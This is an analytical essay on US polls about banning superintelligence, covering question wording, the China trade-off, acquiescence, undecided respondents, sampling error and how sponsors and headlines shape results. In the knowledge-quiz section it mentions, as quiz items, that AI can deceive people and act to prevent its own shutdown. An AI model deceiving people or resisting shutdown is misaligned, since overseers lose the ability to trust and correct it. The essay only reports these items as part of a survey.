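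Dreksler, Law and colleagues warn in GovAI's review *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey results on AI are "heavily dependent on question framing". The findings above seem to conflict with that warning, but both can be right if "framing" covers the answer choices as well as the arguments. Changing the option offered instead of a ban on more powerful AI moved support by 42 points in the same survey, about ten times the range in the table.

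### Competition with China

The usual objection to a ban is that China would keep developing superintelligence, so the most important trade-off to test is between caution and America's lead. In the AI Policy Institute's poll of September 2023, YouGov put this argument to voters in five questions, and according to Vox, a majority rejected it every time. In the one version for which Vox gives percentages, 67% wanted to restrict how powerful AI models could become even though American companies might fall behind China, and 14% disagreed.

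Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, concluded that voters were not concerned about the United States falling behind. His own poll gives some reason to doubt this, since the institute reports that 73% of the same voters wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing and only 9% wanted to let them keep it. Voters may care a lot about falling behind even if they chose the other side of the trade-off.

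Other polls do show support for the race, such as a 2026 CBS News and YouGov poll in which most Americans wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. But when Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% put safe development first and 23% put staying ahead first. The public seems to want to win the race but to value safety more, and to support restricting AI even at the risk of losing.

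There is nothing inconsistent in that. Suppose that a person values an American lead at $a$ and the safety gained from restrictions at $b$, and thinks that restrictions would cost America its lead with probability $p$. Then she will

- want America to be ahead if $a > 0$,
- choose safety over the lead if $b > a$, and
- accept restrictions that put the lead at risk if $b > pa$.

Anyone for whom $b > a > 0$, meaning she wants both things but wants safety more, gives all three answers. She could answer CBS's question without giving anything up, and she might be happiest if both countries slowed down and America stayed ahead.

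The model also predicts that more people will accept a *risk* of falling behind than will choose safety over the lead outright, because $pa$ is never larger than $a$. Among people who took a side, 83% accepted the risk in the 2023 poll, and 76% chose safety in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. These results match the prediction, but two polls with different wordings and samples are weak support for it.

In the June 2026 survey, 71% of voters said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage was a higher priority than giving developers the freedom to innovate. Of the same voters, 69% preferred a focus on safety review to a focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly, so at least 40% gave both answers.

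Some wordings give voters who worry about foreign rivals a reason to choose caution. In a 2024 poll by the institute, which TIME reported, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But voters read that the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter who thought only about beating China could have chosen it. In a Public First poll from about the same time, which also named China, 43% wanted America to stay at the frontier and 35% preferred responsible development. It was the only one of these polls in which the cautious option lost.

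America's New Majority Project asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. This is one of the larger shifts from an argument in any of these surveys. The poll may overstate the effect, because people who answer the same question before and after an argument can easily guess which way the pollster expects them to move. A control group that answered twice without reading about China would have helped.

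None of these questions mentions a ban on superintelligence. For a ban, $p$ depends mostly on whether China joins. If the United States stopped alone, many people would put $p$ close to 1, and under a treaty that China obeyed it could be close to 0. Sanders and Casar rely on international agreements here, and opinion about those is much less one-sided:

- The June 2026 survey found 55% in favor of shared international safety standards and 26% against, after opponents warned that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions. Among Republicans it was 49% to 33%.
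- In a Fox News (2026) poll from May, registered voters split 51% to 49% between coordinating with other countries on AI and acting independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone.
- America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI.

A majority for a ban could therefore shrink once people hear that China might not take part, or might cheat. A pollster could test this by adding "even if China continues" to the question for one random group and "as part of an agreement that includes China" for another. Some answers would still be hard to interpret, because people who think a Chinese superintelligence would be the greatest danger consider America's lead part of safety, and a question that asks them to choose between the two gives them no good answer.

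### Arguments in earlier questions

A poll may present arguments before it asks about a ban, even if the question itself contains none. Survey researchers call it an order effect when people answer a question differently because of what came before it.

The lists of benefits and risks in FLI's 2025 survey may have had such an effect, if respondents rated them before choosing how developers should proceed. Even when the lists are equally long, the one that comes last is freshest in people's minds, and someone who has just called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI may feel inconsistent if they then approve of building it. Reading that superhuman AI is controversial could also affect answers, because waiting for proof of safety seems like the sensible compromise when experts disagree about a danger. About 34% of respondents chose that position.

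But respondents did not believe everything in the briefing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that few of them thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, although they had read that many researchers expected this.

YouGov's two polls of April 2023 show no sign of a large order effect. In the first, people read about the "profound risks" in the pause question just before saying how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. In the second, YouGov moved the pause question later and first asked about human extinction in general. In both polls, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI. However, YouGov also made several other changes between the polls, which might have cancelled out an order effect.

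Another comparison within the second poll is less reassuring. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would bring it about. Anyone worried that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be worried about the human race ending, so naming a specific cause apparently raised reported concern by as much as 23 points. FLI's list named several specific ways in which superhuman AI could go wrong.

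The AI Policy Institute found 82% support for not building smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it, a figure that may have been raised in the same way. If the published results list the questions in the order they were asked, voters had just responded to a statement that began "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems". They had also answered several questions about AI's role in cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. That order would probably have made it harder to disagree that companies should demonstrate control first.

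A simple remedy would be to ask a random half of the sample the main question before any lists or warnings, and the other half afterwards. With FLI's sample of 2,000 and support near 64%, the margin of error for the difference between the halves would be about 4 points.

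## Answer choices and respondents without a settled opinion

Pollsters record an answer from nearly everyone they interview, including people who had no opinion on the subject before the interview. Survey researchers call these people's answers non-attitudes. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March how much they knew about AI, 34% answered "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". Probably fewer people have a settled view on superintelligence than know much about AI. The answer choices probably affect people without a prior opinion most, because they have no view of their own to compare with the choices.

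### Agreeing with whatever the pollster proposes

Some people acquiesce out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an alternative. Schuman and Presser, who also studied the effect of "forbid" and "allow", describe a split-sample experiment on acquiescence in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one random group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another group, about 57% agreed with the reverse, that social conditions were more to blame. A poll using either statement alone would have reported that a majority agreed with it.

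A simple model turns such pairs into an estimate. Let $a$ be the share who agree with anything, and let $s$ be the share of everyone else who really hold the stated view. Then

$$\text{agree with the statement} = a + (1-a)s, \qquad \text{agree with its reverse} = a + (1-a)(1-s).$$

The two add up to $1+a$, so $a$ was about 17% in the crime experiment. The 2023 AIMS survey had a similar pair of statements about slowing AI down, and agreement with the two added up to 108%, which makes $a$ about 8%. If the same share agreed automatically with the AIMS statement about banning smarter-than-human AI, the 63% agreement would fall to 60% among everyone else. With the 17% from the crime experiment, it would fall to 55%. $a$ would have to be 26% to reduce it to an even split, so acquiescence probably exaggerated the majority but is unlikely to be the only reason there was one.

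People also reject statements that they find extreme. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports that only 22% of Americans agreed that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while 50% disagreed. The 22% would include anyone who agreed with every statement, as well as people who believe the claim. But some people who would go along with a mild statement may reject one this dramatic, so the result is a weak guide to how many go along with a statement like "I support banning" something.

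### What to do with the don't-knows

A pollster can let people say "don't know", and can then count those answers in the total or leave them out. If $S$ is the share who support a measure and $O$ the share who oppose it, leaving them out gives

$$\text{support among people who took a side} = \frac{S}{S+O}.$$

Three polls show how much this choice affects the results. 80 Level's *Most of Surveyed Americans Do Not Want Super Intelligent AI* reported the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, and Common Dreams and The Blaze reported the other two, both from September 2026.

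| Poll | Support | Oppose | Took no side | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023: regulation to prevent superintelligence | 63% | 16% | 21% | 80% |
| Data for Progress, 2026: pause and superintelligence ban | 68% | 25% | about 7% | 73% |
| Politico, 2026: pause on more advanced models | 48% | 31% | 22% | 61% |

Among all respondents, Data for Progress found 5 points more support than the AI Policy Institute. Among people who took a side, it found 7 points less. The gap between Data for Progress and Politico shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the gap between the AI Policy Institute and Politico grows from 15 to 19. Someone who wanted to show that support for restrictions had risen since 2023 could compare the 63% with the 68%, and someone who wanted to show that it had fallen could compare the 80% with the 73%. (The questions differ too much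 for either comparison to show a trend.)

Leaving out undecided respondents amounts to assuming that they would split in the same proportions as everyone else. Depending on how they would actually split, support could be anywhere from 63% to 84% in the AI Policy Institute's poll, from 68% to 75% in Data for Progress's, and from 48% to about 70% in Politico's. The share of all respondents is the better answer to "how many Americans support this?", because it doesn't credit anyone with a view they did not express. The share among people who took a side is often better for comparing polls, since one pollster may have displayed a "don't know" button and another may have accepted that answer only from people who insisted. Schuman and Presser found that offering a "don't know" option usually drew people from both sides in roughly equal proportions, which would leave that share, $S/(S+O)$, about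 the same.

Leaving out a "don't know" option hides how unsure people are. The AI Policy Institute's May survey asked whether to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, and 30% chose "don't know" even after reading a paragraph of arguments. When the institute offered the same people only "faster" or "slower" for AI progress, everyone appeared to have a view, although 17% had just been unsure about stopping or slowing it.

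A midpoint is harder to interpret than a "don't know", because it can be a real position, a mild leaning or a polite refusal to answer. In early 2023, Monmouth University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 9% said more good, 41% more harm and 46% equal amounts. About three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question with finer degrees of good and harm, and estimated that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. Perhaps many people with a slight leaning chose the middle in Monmouth's poll because the other answers seemed too strong. If so, most of them leaned toward good, because optimists were 18% of those who took a side in Monmouth's poll and 61% in Rethink Priorities' poll. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" also contributed to the difference. Excluding "don't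 know" answers makes polls with different "don't know" options easier to compare, but excluding midpoint answers would be misleading here.

### Totals that no single answer received

A reported majority often combines strong and weaker support. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause in June 2023, 30% strongly supported it and 26% somewhat supported it, according to AI Impacts. "56% support a pause" is a fair summary, but it omits that only slightly more than half of the supporters felt strongly.

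That sum combines two strengths of one opinion, while the 64% in the 2025 FLI survey combines two policies, never developing superhuman AI and waiting until it is safe. The same distribution can support other totals:

| Total | Positions included | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should develop it yet | Never; only once it is safe | 64% |
| Somebody may develop it at some point | Only once it is safe; through normal business processes; as quickly as possible | about 50% |
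| Did not choose the fastest option | Everything except "as quickly as possible", including unsure | 95% |

The people who chose "only once it is safe" appear in both of the first two rows, so advocates of a ban and advocates of building superintelligence carefully can both correctly count them as allies. However, the 50% may include some people who think that nobody can ever meet the condition. The Future of Life Institute stresses that only 5% support "fast, unregulated development", but not all of the other 95% oppose the current approach. They include people who chose normal business processes and people who were ambiguous or unsure.

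### Three accounts of answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse analyzed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He found that on a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the longer interval would have produced more changes. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions on this question and that the rest were answering more or less at random.

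If a share $k$ have firm opinions and everyone else tosses a coin each time, the share who give the same answer twice is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}.$$

Thirteen in twenty is 65%, so $k$ is only 30%. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen objected that vague questions could also cause this instability, because a person with a steady view may read an ambiguous question differently each time. The word "superintelligence" is vague enough to have this effect.

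Converse's findings imply that different people may have supported a ban in two polls with the same result. If people without opinions answer at random between support and opposition, they also pull the result toward 50%, so the poll understates the majority among people with opinions. Suppose that 63% of respondents support a ban but only 60% have firm opinions. The other 40% contribute 20 points of support, which leaves 43 points from people with opinions. About 72% of that group (43/60) therefore support the ban. Acquiescence has the opposite effect, so knowing that many respondents have no opinion isn't enough to tell whether a reported majority is too high or too low.

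George Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the "1975 Public Affairs Act" should be repealed. No such act existed, but about a third of respondents gave an opinion on it. The share fell to one in ten or less when the researchers first asked whether people had an opinion on the matter. Even without that question, two-thirds said they didn't know, so most people do not invent opinions. Those who do may not be answering at random. Schuman and Presser, who ran a similar test with real but obscure bills, thought that people made an educated guess about what the bill did and answered sensibly based on that guess.

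Unlike questions about the fictitious act, superintelligence polls usually include an explanation of the subject. Still, someone who knows nothing about superintelligence could guess that it is another powerful technology controlled by large companies, and answer according to how much they trust those companies. That answer would be sincere, but poor evidence of whether they prefer a permanent ban, a conditional ban or strict regulation. Pollsters could first ask whether people have an opinion. After its 2023 poll on pausing AI research, Rethink Priorities warned that more work was needed to be sure such questions measured "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

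John Zaller proposed in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people have many half-formed opinions on an issue, with reasons on both sides, and answer from whichever reasons come to mind. He and Stanley Feldman had tested this idea in 1987 by asking people to say aloud what they were thinking as they answered policy questions, and many mentioned conflicting reasons.

The idea also explains a 1948 experiment by Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley. When asked first whether the United States should let in Communist reporters, 36% of Americans said yes, compared with 73% of those who had just answered whether Russia should let in American reporters. The earlier question made people think of fairness, which they then applied to their answer.

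In Zaller's model, a person who has $F$ reasons in mind for a ban and $U$ against supports it with probability

$$\frac{F}{F+U}.$$

Someone with three reasons for a ban and two against would support it 60% of the time. If the question reminds her of one more danger, that rises to 67% (four in six), even though she has not changed her mind about anything.

Many Americans seem to have no settled opinion on AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports that 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both items, at least 21% agreed with both. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) recorded 1,087 adults answering questions about AI aloud, in their own words. The largest group, 33%, were concerned but had mixed feelings. Most leaned against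 using AI in war when the question was general, but when it described AI processing targeting data in Iran, more people supported that use than opposed it. The Iran example made people think of AI as a tool for analysis, while the general question seems to have reminded some of them of films.

If some respondents have no opinion, as Converse argued, pollsters should let them say so and report them separately. If they instead have several conflicting reasons, as Zaller argued, screening them out loses people with real concerns, so it would be better to ask the question in several balanced ways and publish the full range of results. A pollster could find out which problem is worse by interviewing the same people again a month later and asking them to explain both answers. No published poll on a superintelligence ban appears to have done this.

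### Supporting several policies at once

The 2025 FLI survey offers a partial test because respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI separately, from strong support to strong opposition. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and 12% opposition, and an immediate pause had 64% support. At least 37% of adults must therefore have supported both, even though development cannot stop and continue slowly at the same time.

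A respondent can consistently support both a pause and regulation. Someone who thinks AI development is reckless might see either policy as an improvement. Separate ratings show which policies people find acceptable, so the 64% for a pause should not be read as the share who would choose a pause over regulation.

It is harder to explain the ratings of unrestricted development. Bryson Gillette found that 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported it, but heavy regulation was the approach this group supported most. Since more than half backed each policy, some people must have backed both. The guaranteed overlap is small, however. If heavy regulation had only slightly more support than unrestricted development, the overlap could be as low as

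$$52\% + 52\% - 100\% = 4\%.$$

The group might consist mostly of two camps with opposite views, or of people who clicked "support" for everything. The published tables don't give the overlap or the number of AI workers. If there were 60 AI workers, the margin of error for the 52% would be about 13 points.

Better evidence comes from the roughly 300 people who scored low on the survey's quiz about AI. When they rated approaches separately, 39% supported unrestricted development. When they had to choose one position, only 21% supported developing expert-level AI under current conditions, and 23% superhuman AI. So at least 16% of them supported unrestricted development in general but did not choose a position close to it for superhuman AI. Acquiescence is a likely cause, although "unrestricted development" of advanced AI might also have sounded milder than what the single-choice question described.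 Their second most popular approach was an immediate pause, about as far from unrestricted development as any on the list.

### Are better-informed people more cautious?

Supporters of a ban can reply that people without settled opinions would become more cautious if they learned more. The same quiz, which covered 16 abilities that AI might have, seems to support this claim.

| Quiz score | Share of sample | Not bought in on superhuman AI | Ambiguous | Bought in |
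|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | 72% | 13% | 13% |
| Moderate (8–11 correct) | 61% | 64% | 16% | 15% |
| Low (0–7 correct) | 15% | 49% | 20% | 23% |

Part of the difference comes from people outside the three classes, who make up about 8% of low scorers and 2% of high scorers. Without them, opposition is 73% among high scorers and 53% among low scorers, still a gap of 20 points.

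High scorers were also more likely than low scorers to consider both risks and benefits good reasons, but the difference was larger for risks. Averaged over the six risks of superhuman AI, about 75% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers considered them good reasons not to develop it. The gap for extinction alone was 31 points. For the six benefits, the averages were 62% and 54%.

But respondents got credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and for saying that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Believing those two things is a reason to be cautious, so the score partly measures the concern it is supposed to explain. If two people each get 10 of the other 14 items right, the one who believes both statements scores 12 and joins the high group, while the one who doubts both scores 10 and stays in the moderate group.

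Including the items is defensible because they test facts about current AI that a well-informed person should know, but a worried person might also get them right by assuming the worst. Quiz scores may also reflect carelessness. Each item had six possible answers, so someone who clicked at random would get about three of the 16 right if only one answer per item counted as correct. Such respondents would fall into the low-scoring group and also answer the main question at random, which would make low scorers look less opposed than they are.

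Other measures of knowledge give the opposite result. Among people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development. They made up 36% of those who were bought in on superhuman AI, while most of those who were not bought in reported basic knowledge or none. Self-ratings measure confidence as much as knowledge, and people who work in technology or enjoy using AI may have other reasons to favor it. Bryson Gillette notes that people who claimed the most experience tended to share the views of low scorers.

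In a more recent survey, most people wanted more regulation however much they used AI, though heavy users were slightly less likely to. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 71% of non-users, 70% of light users and 63% of heavy users thought there was too little regulation. The 8-point gap between non-users (253 respondents) and heavy users (483) is barely larger than its margin of error, but heavy users had also been the least likely to want more regulation in February and March.

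The reply is therefore plausible for people who learn what current systems can do wrong, but doubtful for people who only use AI more or feel that they understand it. Bryson Gillette could test part of it with its existing data by removing the deception and shutdown items from the knowledge score and checking whether opposition still rises with the score. Testing whether information itself changes opinions would require a new experiment in which a random half of respondents read an accurate account of what AI can and cannot do before answering.

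## Samples, sponsors and headlines

A well-worded question can still produce a misleading percentage if the people who answer it differ from the public. That risk depends largely on how the pollster recruited them.

For a probability sample, the pollster draws at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as a postal file of home addresses. Many firms build a standing panel this way and then survey its members online. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* notes that the pollster knows each address's chance of selection, but not the chance that the person living there will agree to join. The members of an opt-in panel volunteer, for example by answering an advertisement or signing up on a website that pays for surveys. The pollster tries to make them resemble the population by setting quotas and weighting the answers. The publisher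 of a reader poll usually makes no such corrections and counts whoever clicks.

In September 2025 the news site Live Science asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports 1,787 responses. Of these readers, 46% wanted to stop AI development now, 30% wanted to delay it until there were safeguards, 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks, and 5% thought AI would never get that far.

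A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.3 points. But the number of responses tells us nothing about who responded. Suppose that a share $p$ of the public wants to stop AI, and that these people are $r$ times as likely as everyone else to vote in the poll. The poll will then report

$$\frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)}.$$

Public First found in 2024 that 22% of American adults wanted to ban new AI research immediately. If $p$ is 22% and $r$ is 3, the reader poll would show 46%. Nobody knows the value of $r$. The formula doesn't include the number of votes, so collecting more of them would not correct the result.

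### What the margin of error leaves out

For a simple random sample of $n$ people and a result near 50%, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 2,000 interviews, this is 2.2 points, the same margin that Bryson Gillette states for the 2025 FLI survey. The firm therefore did not adjust its margin for weighting, although it weighted its sample.

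Weighting usually widens the margin, because the result then depends more heavily on some people's answers than on others'. A standard approximation converts the weights $w_i$ into an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted interviews that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the first section's invented sample of 700 older and 300 younger people, the weights are about 0.71 and 1.67. These weights reduce the effective sample size from 1,000 to 840 and raise the margin of error from 3.1 to 3.4 points.

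The same reasoning works backwards from a published margin. The AI Policy Institute gives ±4.2 points for the 1,007 interviews in its June 2026 survey, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{0.98}{0.042}\right)^2 \approx 545.$$

The institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, which probably accounts for some of the loss.

Pollsters differ in which margin of error they publish. The Harris Poll and HarrisX (2026) give the simple margin for a survey of voters from opt-in panels. Cluverius and Castro Cornejo (2026), in *National Survey of American Adults*, state that their margin for a YouGov sample includes the effects of weighting. The margins in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include these effects too. The AP-NORC Center (2026) and the AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) also give margins well above the simple figure.

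| Survey | Interviews | Stated margin | Simple random sampling | Implied effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, 2025 | 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.2 | about 2,000 |
| The Harris Poll and HarrisX, July 2026 | 1,776 | ±2.3 | ±2.3 | about 1,800 |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | 2,830 | ±2.4 | ±1.8 | about 1,670 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 | about 545 |
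| Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, March 2026 | 1,000 | ±4.05 | ±3.1 | about 585 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | ±3.5 | ±2.7 | about 790 |
| AP-NORC Center, June 2026 | 3,040 | ±2.8 | ±1.8 | about 1,225 |

The FLI survey's stated margin of error is smaller than AP-NORC's, which makes it look more precise even though AP-NORC did a thousand more interviews. If weighting reduced the FLI survey's precision as much as it reduced Annenberg's, the FLI margin would be about 2.8 points. The 64% would still be a majority, but the larger margin matters when comparing small groups within the sample.

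Even a correct margin covers only chance, while a change in wording can shift the result in every sample the pollster draws. The 42-point drop in support for a ban when voters could choose guardrails instead, for example, was ten times the AI Policy Institute's stated margin. Suppose that a question's wording moves the result by $b$ points from what a better question would give, and that chance adds a typical error of $s$ points. The total typical error is

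$$\sqrt{b^2 + s^2}.$$

With $b = 10$ and 1,000 interviews, $s$ is about 1.6 and the total is 10.1 points. With 100,000 interviews, the total would fall only to 10.0.

### Careless, false and automated answers

The way a poll recruits people can also cause an error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Pew Research Center tested this in 2021 by giving the same questionnaire to three probability panels and three opt-in samples, each of about 5,000 adults, and comparing the answers with official figures on 28 subjects such as health, work and voting. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. Chance alone would produce an average error of well under a point in samples that large. But all three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, probably because people who join panels are unusually engaged in politics.

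These official figures describe facts about people's lives, and no census records what Americans think about superintelligence, so the 5.8 points don't apply directly to a poll about banning it. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, the center's vice president of methods, accepts that opt-in and probability polls may give similar results for the opinions of adults as a whole, but also notes that bad weighting has caused large errors in some probability-based election polls.

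Much of the trouble with opt-in samples comes from people who click through surveys for the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a November 2024 survey in which Pew asked 11,114 opt-in respondents questions designed to catch such people. Six percent claimed to use Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew made up, and 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. In total, 18% failed at least one of four such questions. An automated screening service flagged nearly half of all respondents, but some of those flagged were probably genuine.

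Before any screening, 7% of respondents answered "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions. Removing those who fell for the traps reduced this share to 1%. Keeping only people whom Pew could match to a voter file raised it to 12%, because many honest respondents had refused to give their names.

Kennedy calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 apiece, could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in panels. On Pew's own panel, the same person could make about $22. Mercer classified only 1% of the written answers in the 2024 survey as probably AI-generated, but these were easy to spot, and he warns that he may have missed subtler ones. AI systems have also improved a great deal in the almost two years since that survey.

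Inattentive answers probably raise agreement with statements, such as the AIMS statement about banning smarter-than-human AI. Forced choices have no "yes" option, but Mercer reports that inattentive people tend to pick answers near the top. In the AI Policy Institute's published questions, the ban is listed second when paired with no regulation and first when paired with guardrails. If voters saw the options in that order, inattentive answers would have made the measured drop of 42 points smaller than the real one.

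Random answers distort small percentages the most. If 7% of the FLI sample clicked at random among six answers about superhuman AI, they would add more than a point to each answer. That would hardly affect the 64%, but it would make up almost a quarter of the 5% who chose development "as quickly as possible".

Bogus respondents can also distort subgroup results, because they often claim to be young or Hispanic. In a 2022 Pew Research Center experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The low scorers on Bryson Gillette's AI quiz were disproportionately young and Hispanic, and support among them was fairly high for both unrestricted development and an immediate pause. The firm didn't specify in its methodology note whether its panel was opt-in, but if it was, some of these respondents may have been answering only to collect a reward.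 The 52% support for unrestricted development among people who said they worked in AI is suspect for the same reason.

The AI Policy Institute polls opt-in panels. To test them, it had YouGov repeat some of its questions word for word in 2023, and the results matched closely. But YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so this check could not reveal an error common to both.

### Comparisons with Annenberg's probability surveys

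The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a probability-based panel about AI twice in 2026. Its report *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) covers the first survey, which the research firm SSRS conducted in February and March, mostly online with a few telephone interviews. Annenberg did not ask about superintelligence or a ban, but three of its questions are similar enough to those in other polls for a rough comparison.

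| Subject | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Other poll |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 68% say the government has done too little, 8% too much | FLI, 2025: 73% support heavily regulated development, 12% oppose it |
| Data centers nearby | 61% oppose, 14% support | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: 57% would ban them, 21% would allow them without AI-specific rules |
| AI's overall effect | 39% negative, 18% positive | YouGov, March 2025: 40% negative, 29% positive |

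The data-center questions are the most similar in subject and date, and opposition differs by only 4 points. That is far less than the 19-point drop in support for the local ban when guardrails were the alternative. The third comparison is less reassuring because of the gap in positive answers, but the polls were taken more than a year apart, and 35% of Annenberg's respondents chose an option for equally good and bad effects.

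Among the 2026 polls on the pace of AI, the two from probability panels, Pew's and AP-NORC's, were only a point apart, while the others differed by up to 14 points. With so few polls, the agreement may be luck.

Party gaps vary more from poll to poll. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", with gaps of two to six points on its main safety items. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, a gap of 22 points. Republicans may have taken that question as a criticism of Trump's administration. Careless respondents could also narrow the gap in an opt-in poll, because people who click at random give similar answers whichever party they claim.

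Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, so its surveys help show how stable opinions are. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64 for the expected effect of AI and 0.55 for local data centers, on a scale where random answers would give about 0 and perfectly stable ones 1. Yet opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% in four months, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of about 7 to 17 points. Answers about a superintelligence ban may be even less stable, since most people know less about superintelligence than about data centers.

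### How sponsors shape results

Most polls about banning superintelligence come from organizations with a position on AI. In a press release about its December 2023 poll, the AI Policy Institute describes its "core mission" as "to demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns" about AI and wants regulation. Such an organization can still conduct an accurate survey, but it decides what to ask about, which arguments to include and which result to put in the title. Each decision can favor its position without anyone falsifying a number.

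The institute's 2026 report promises "balanced framing", for instance, and many of its questions do give both sides. Its three statements about keeping AI under control give only one, and they received the highest agreement of all, from 82% to 86%. It does publish every question, including the one in which a ban lost to guardrails by 45 points. (That result also suits an organization that argues for regulation.)

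ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that generally favors faster adoption of new technology. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* accuses Blue Rose Research of presenting a Democratic messaging exercise as a survey of opinion about AI. ITIF makes several specific complaints:

- Blue Rose made people choose between helping workers, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit", and encouraging tech companies, even if they profit while eliminating jobs.
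- It described the economy as "already rigged for the elite" before measuring people's views.
- It led with the 69% who thought superintelligence would be "mostly harmful" and gave less prominence to an almost even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic.
- It tested a political advertisement that claimed AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF says has no credible basis.

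The first complaint is persuasive. Both options have a drawback, but most people would mind losing their jobs much more than lower profits for technology companies. The third complaint is weaker, because a person can be optimistic about AI and still think superintelligence would do harm. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% gave both answers. ITIF dismisses superintelligence as a "science-fiction hypothetical" and would rather emphasize the even split, which is also an editorial choice. ITIF has as much of a stake in the debate as Blue Rose, because it holds that technology raises living standards.

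Defenders of sponsored polls can reply that ITIF was able to make these criticisms because Blue Rose published its wording, and that independent pollsters often get similar results. Blue Rose's 57% for AI moving "too fast" was 6 points lower than Pew's result the month before. The second reply is a good one for questions about regulation or the pace of AI, which Annenberg, Pew and AP-NORC have also asked. It works less well for a ban on superintelligence, because advocacy groups have asked most of those questions and independent pollsters have rarely repeated them.

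### From the data to the headline

The description of the 64% changed as it moved from FLI's survey to the press:

| Document | What the 64% want |
|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, survey report | Never develop superhuman AI, or develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe |
| Future of Life Institute, highlights | No development until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
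| Hardin, press release | No development until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable |
| Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, for Fortune | No development until it is provably safe and controllable |

The press release left out the people who answered "never", 30% of all adults. Its description literally applies to them, since someone who never wants superintelligence also doesn't want it before it is safe, but it suggests that they would accept it once it is. The description also mentions scientific agreement, a condition in FLI's Statement but not in Bryson Gillette's account of the answers. This made the public seem to agree with the Statement more closely than it did, and hid how many people wanted something stricter.

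FLI's president, Max Tegmark, went further in the same release, saying "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 95% is everyone except the 5% who chose development "as quickly as possible", so it includes about 31% of adults who were not among the 64% either. Companies competing through normal business processes might well produce a race, and none of the published questions was about whether people wanted one.

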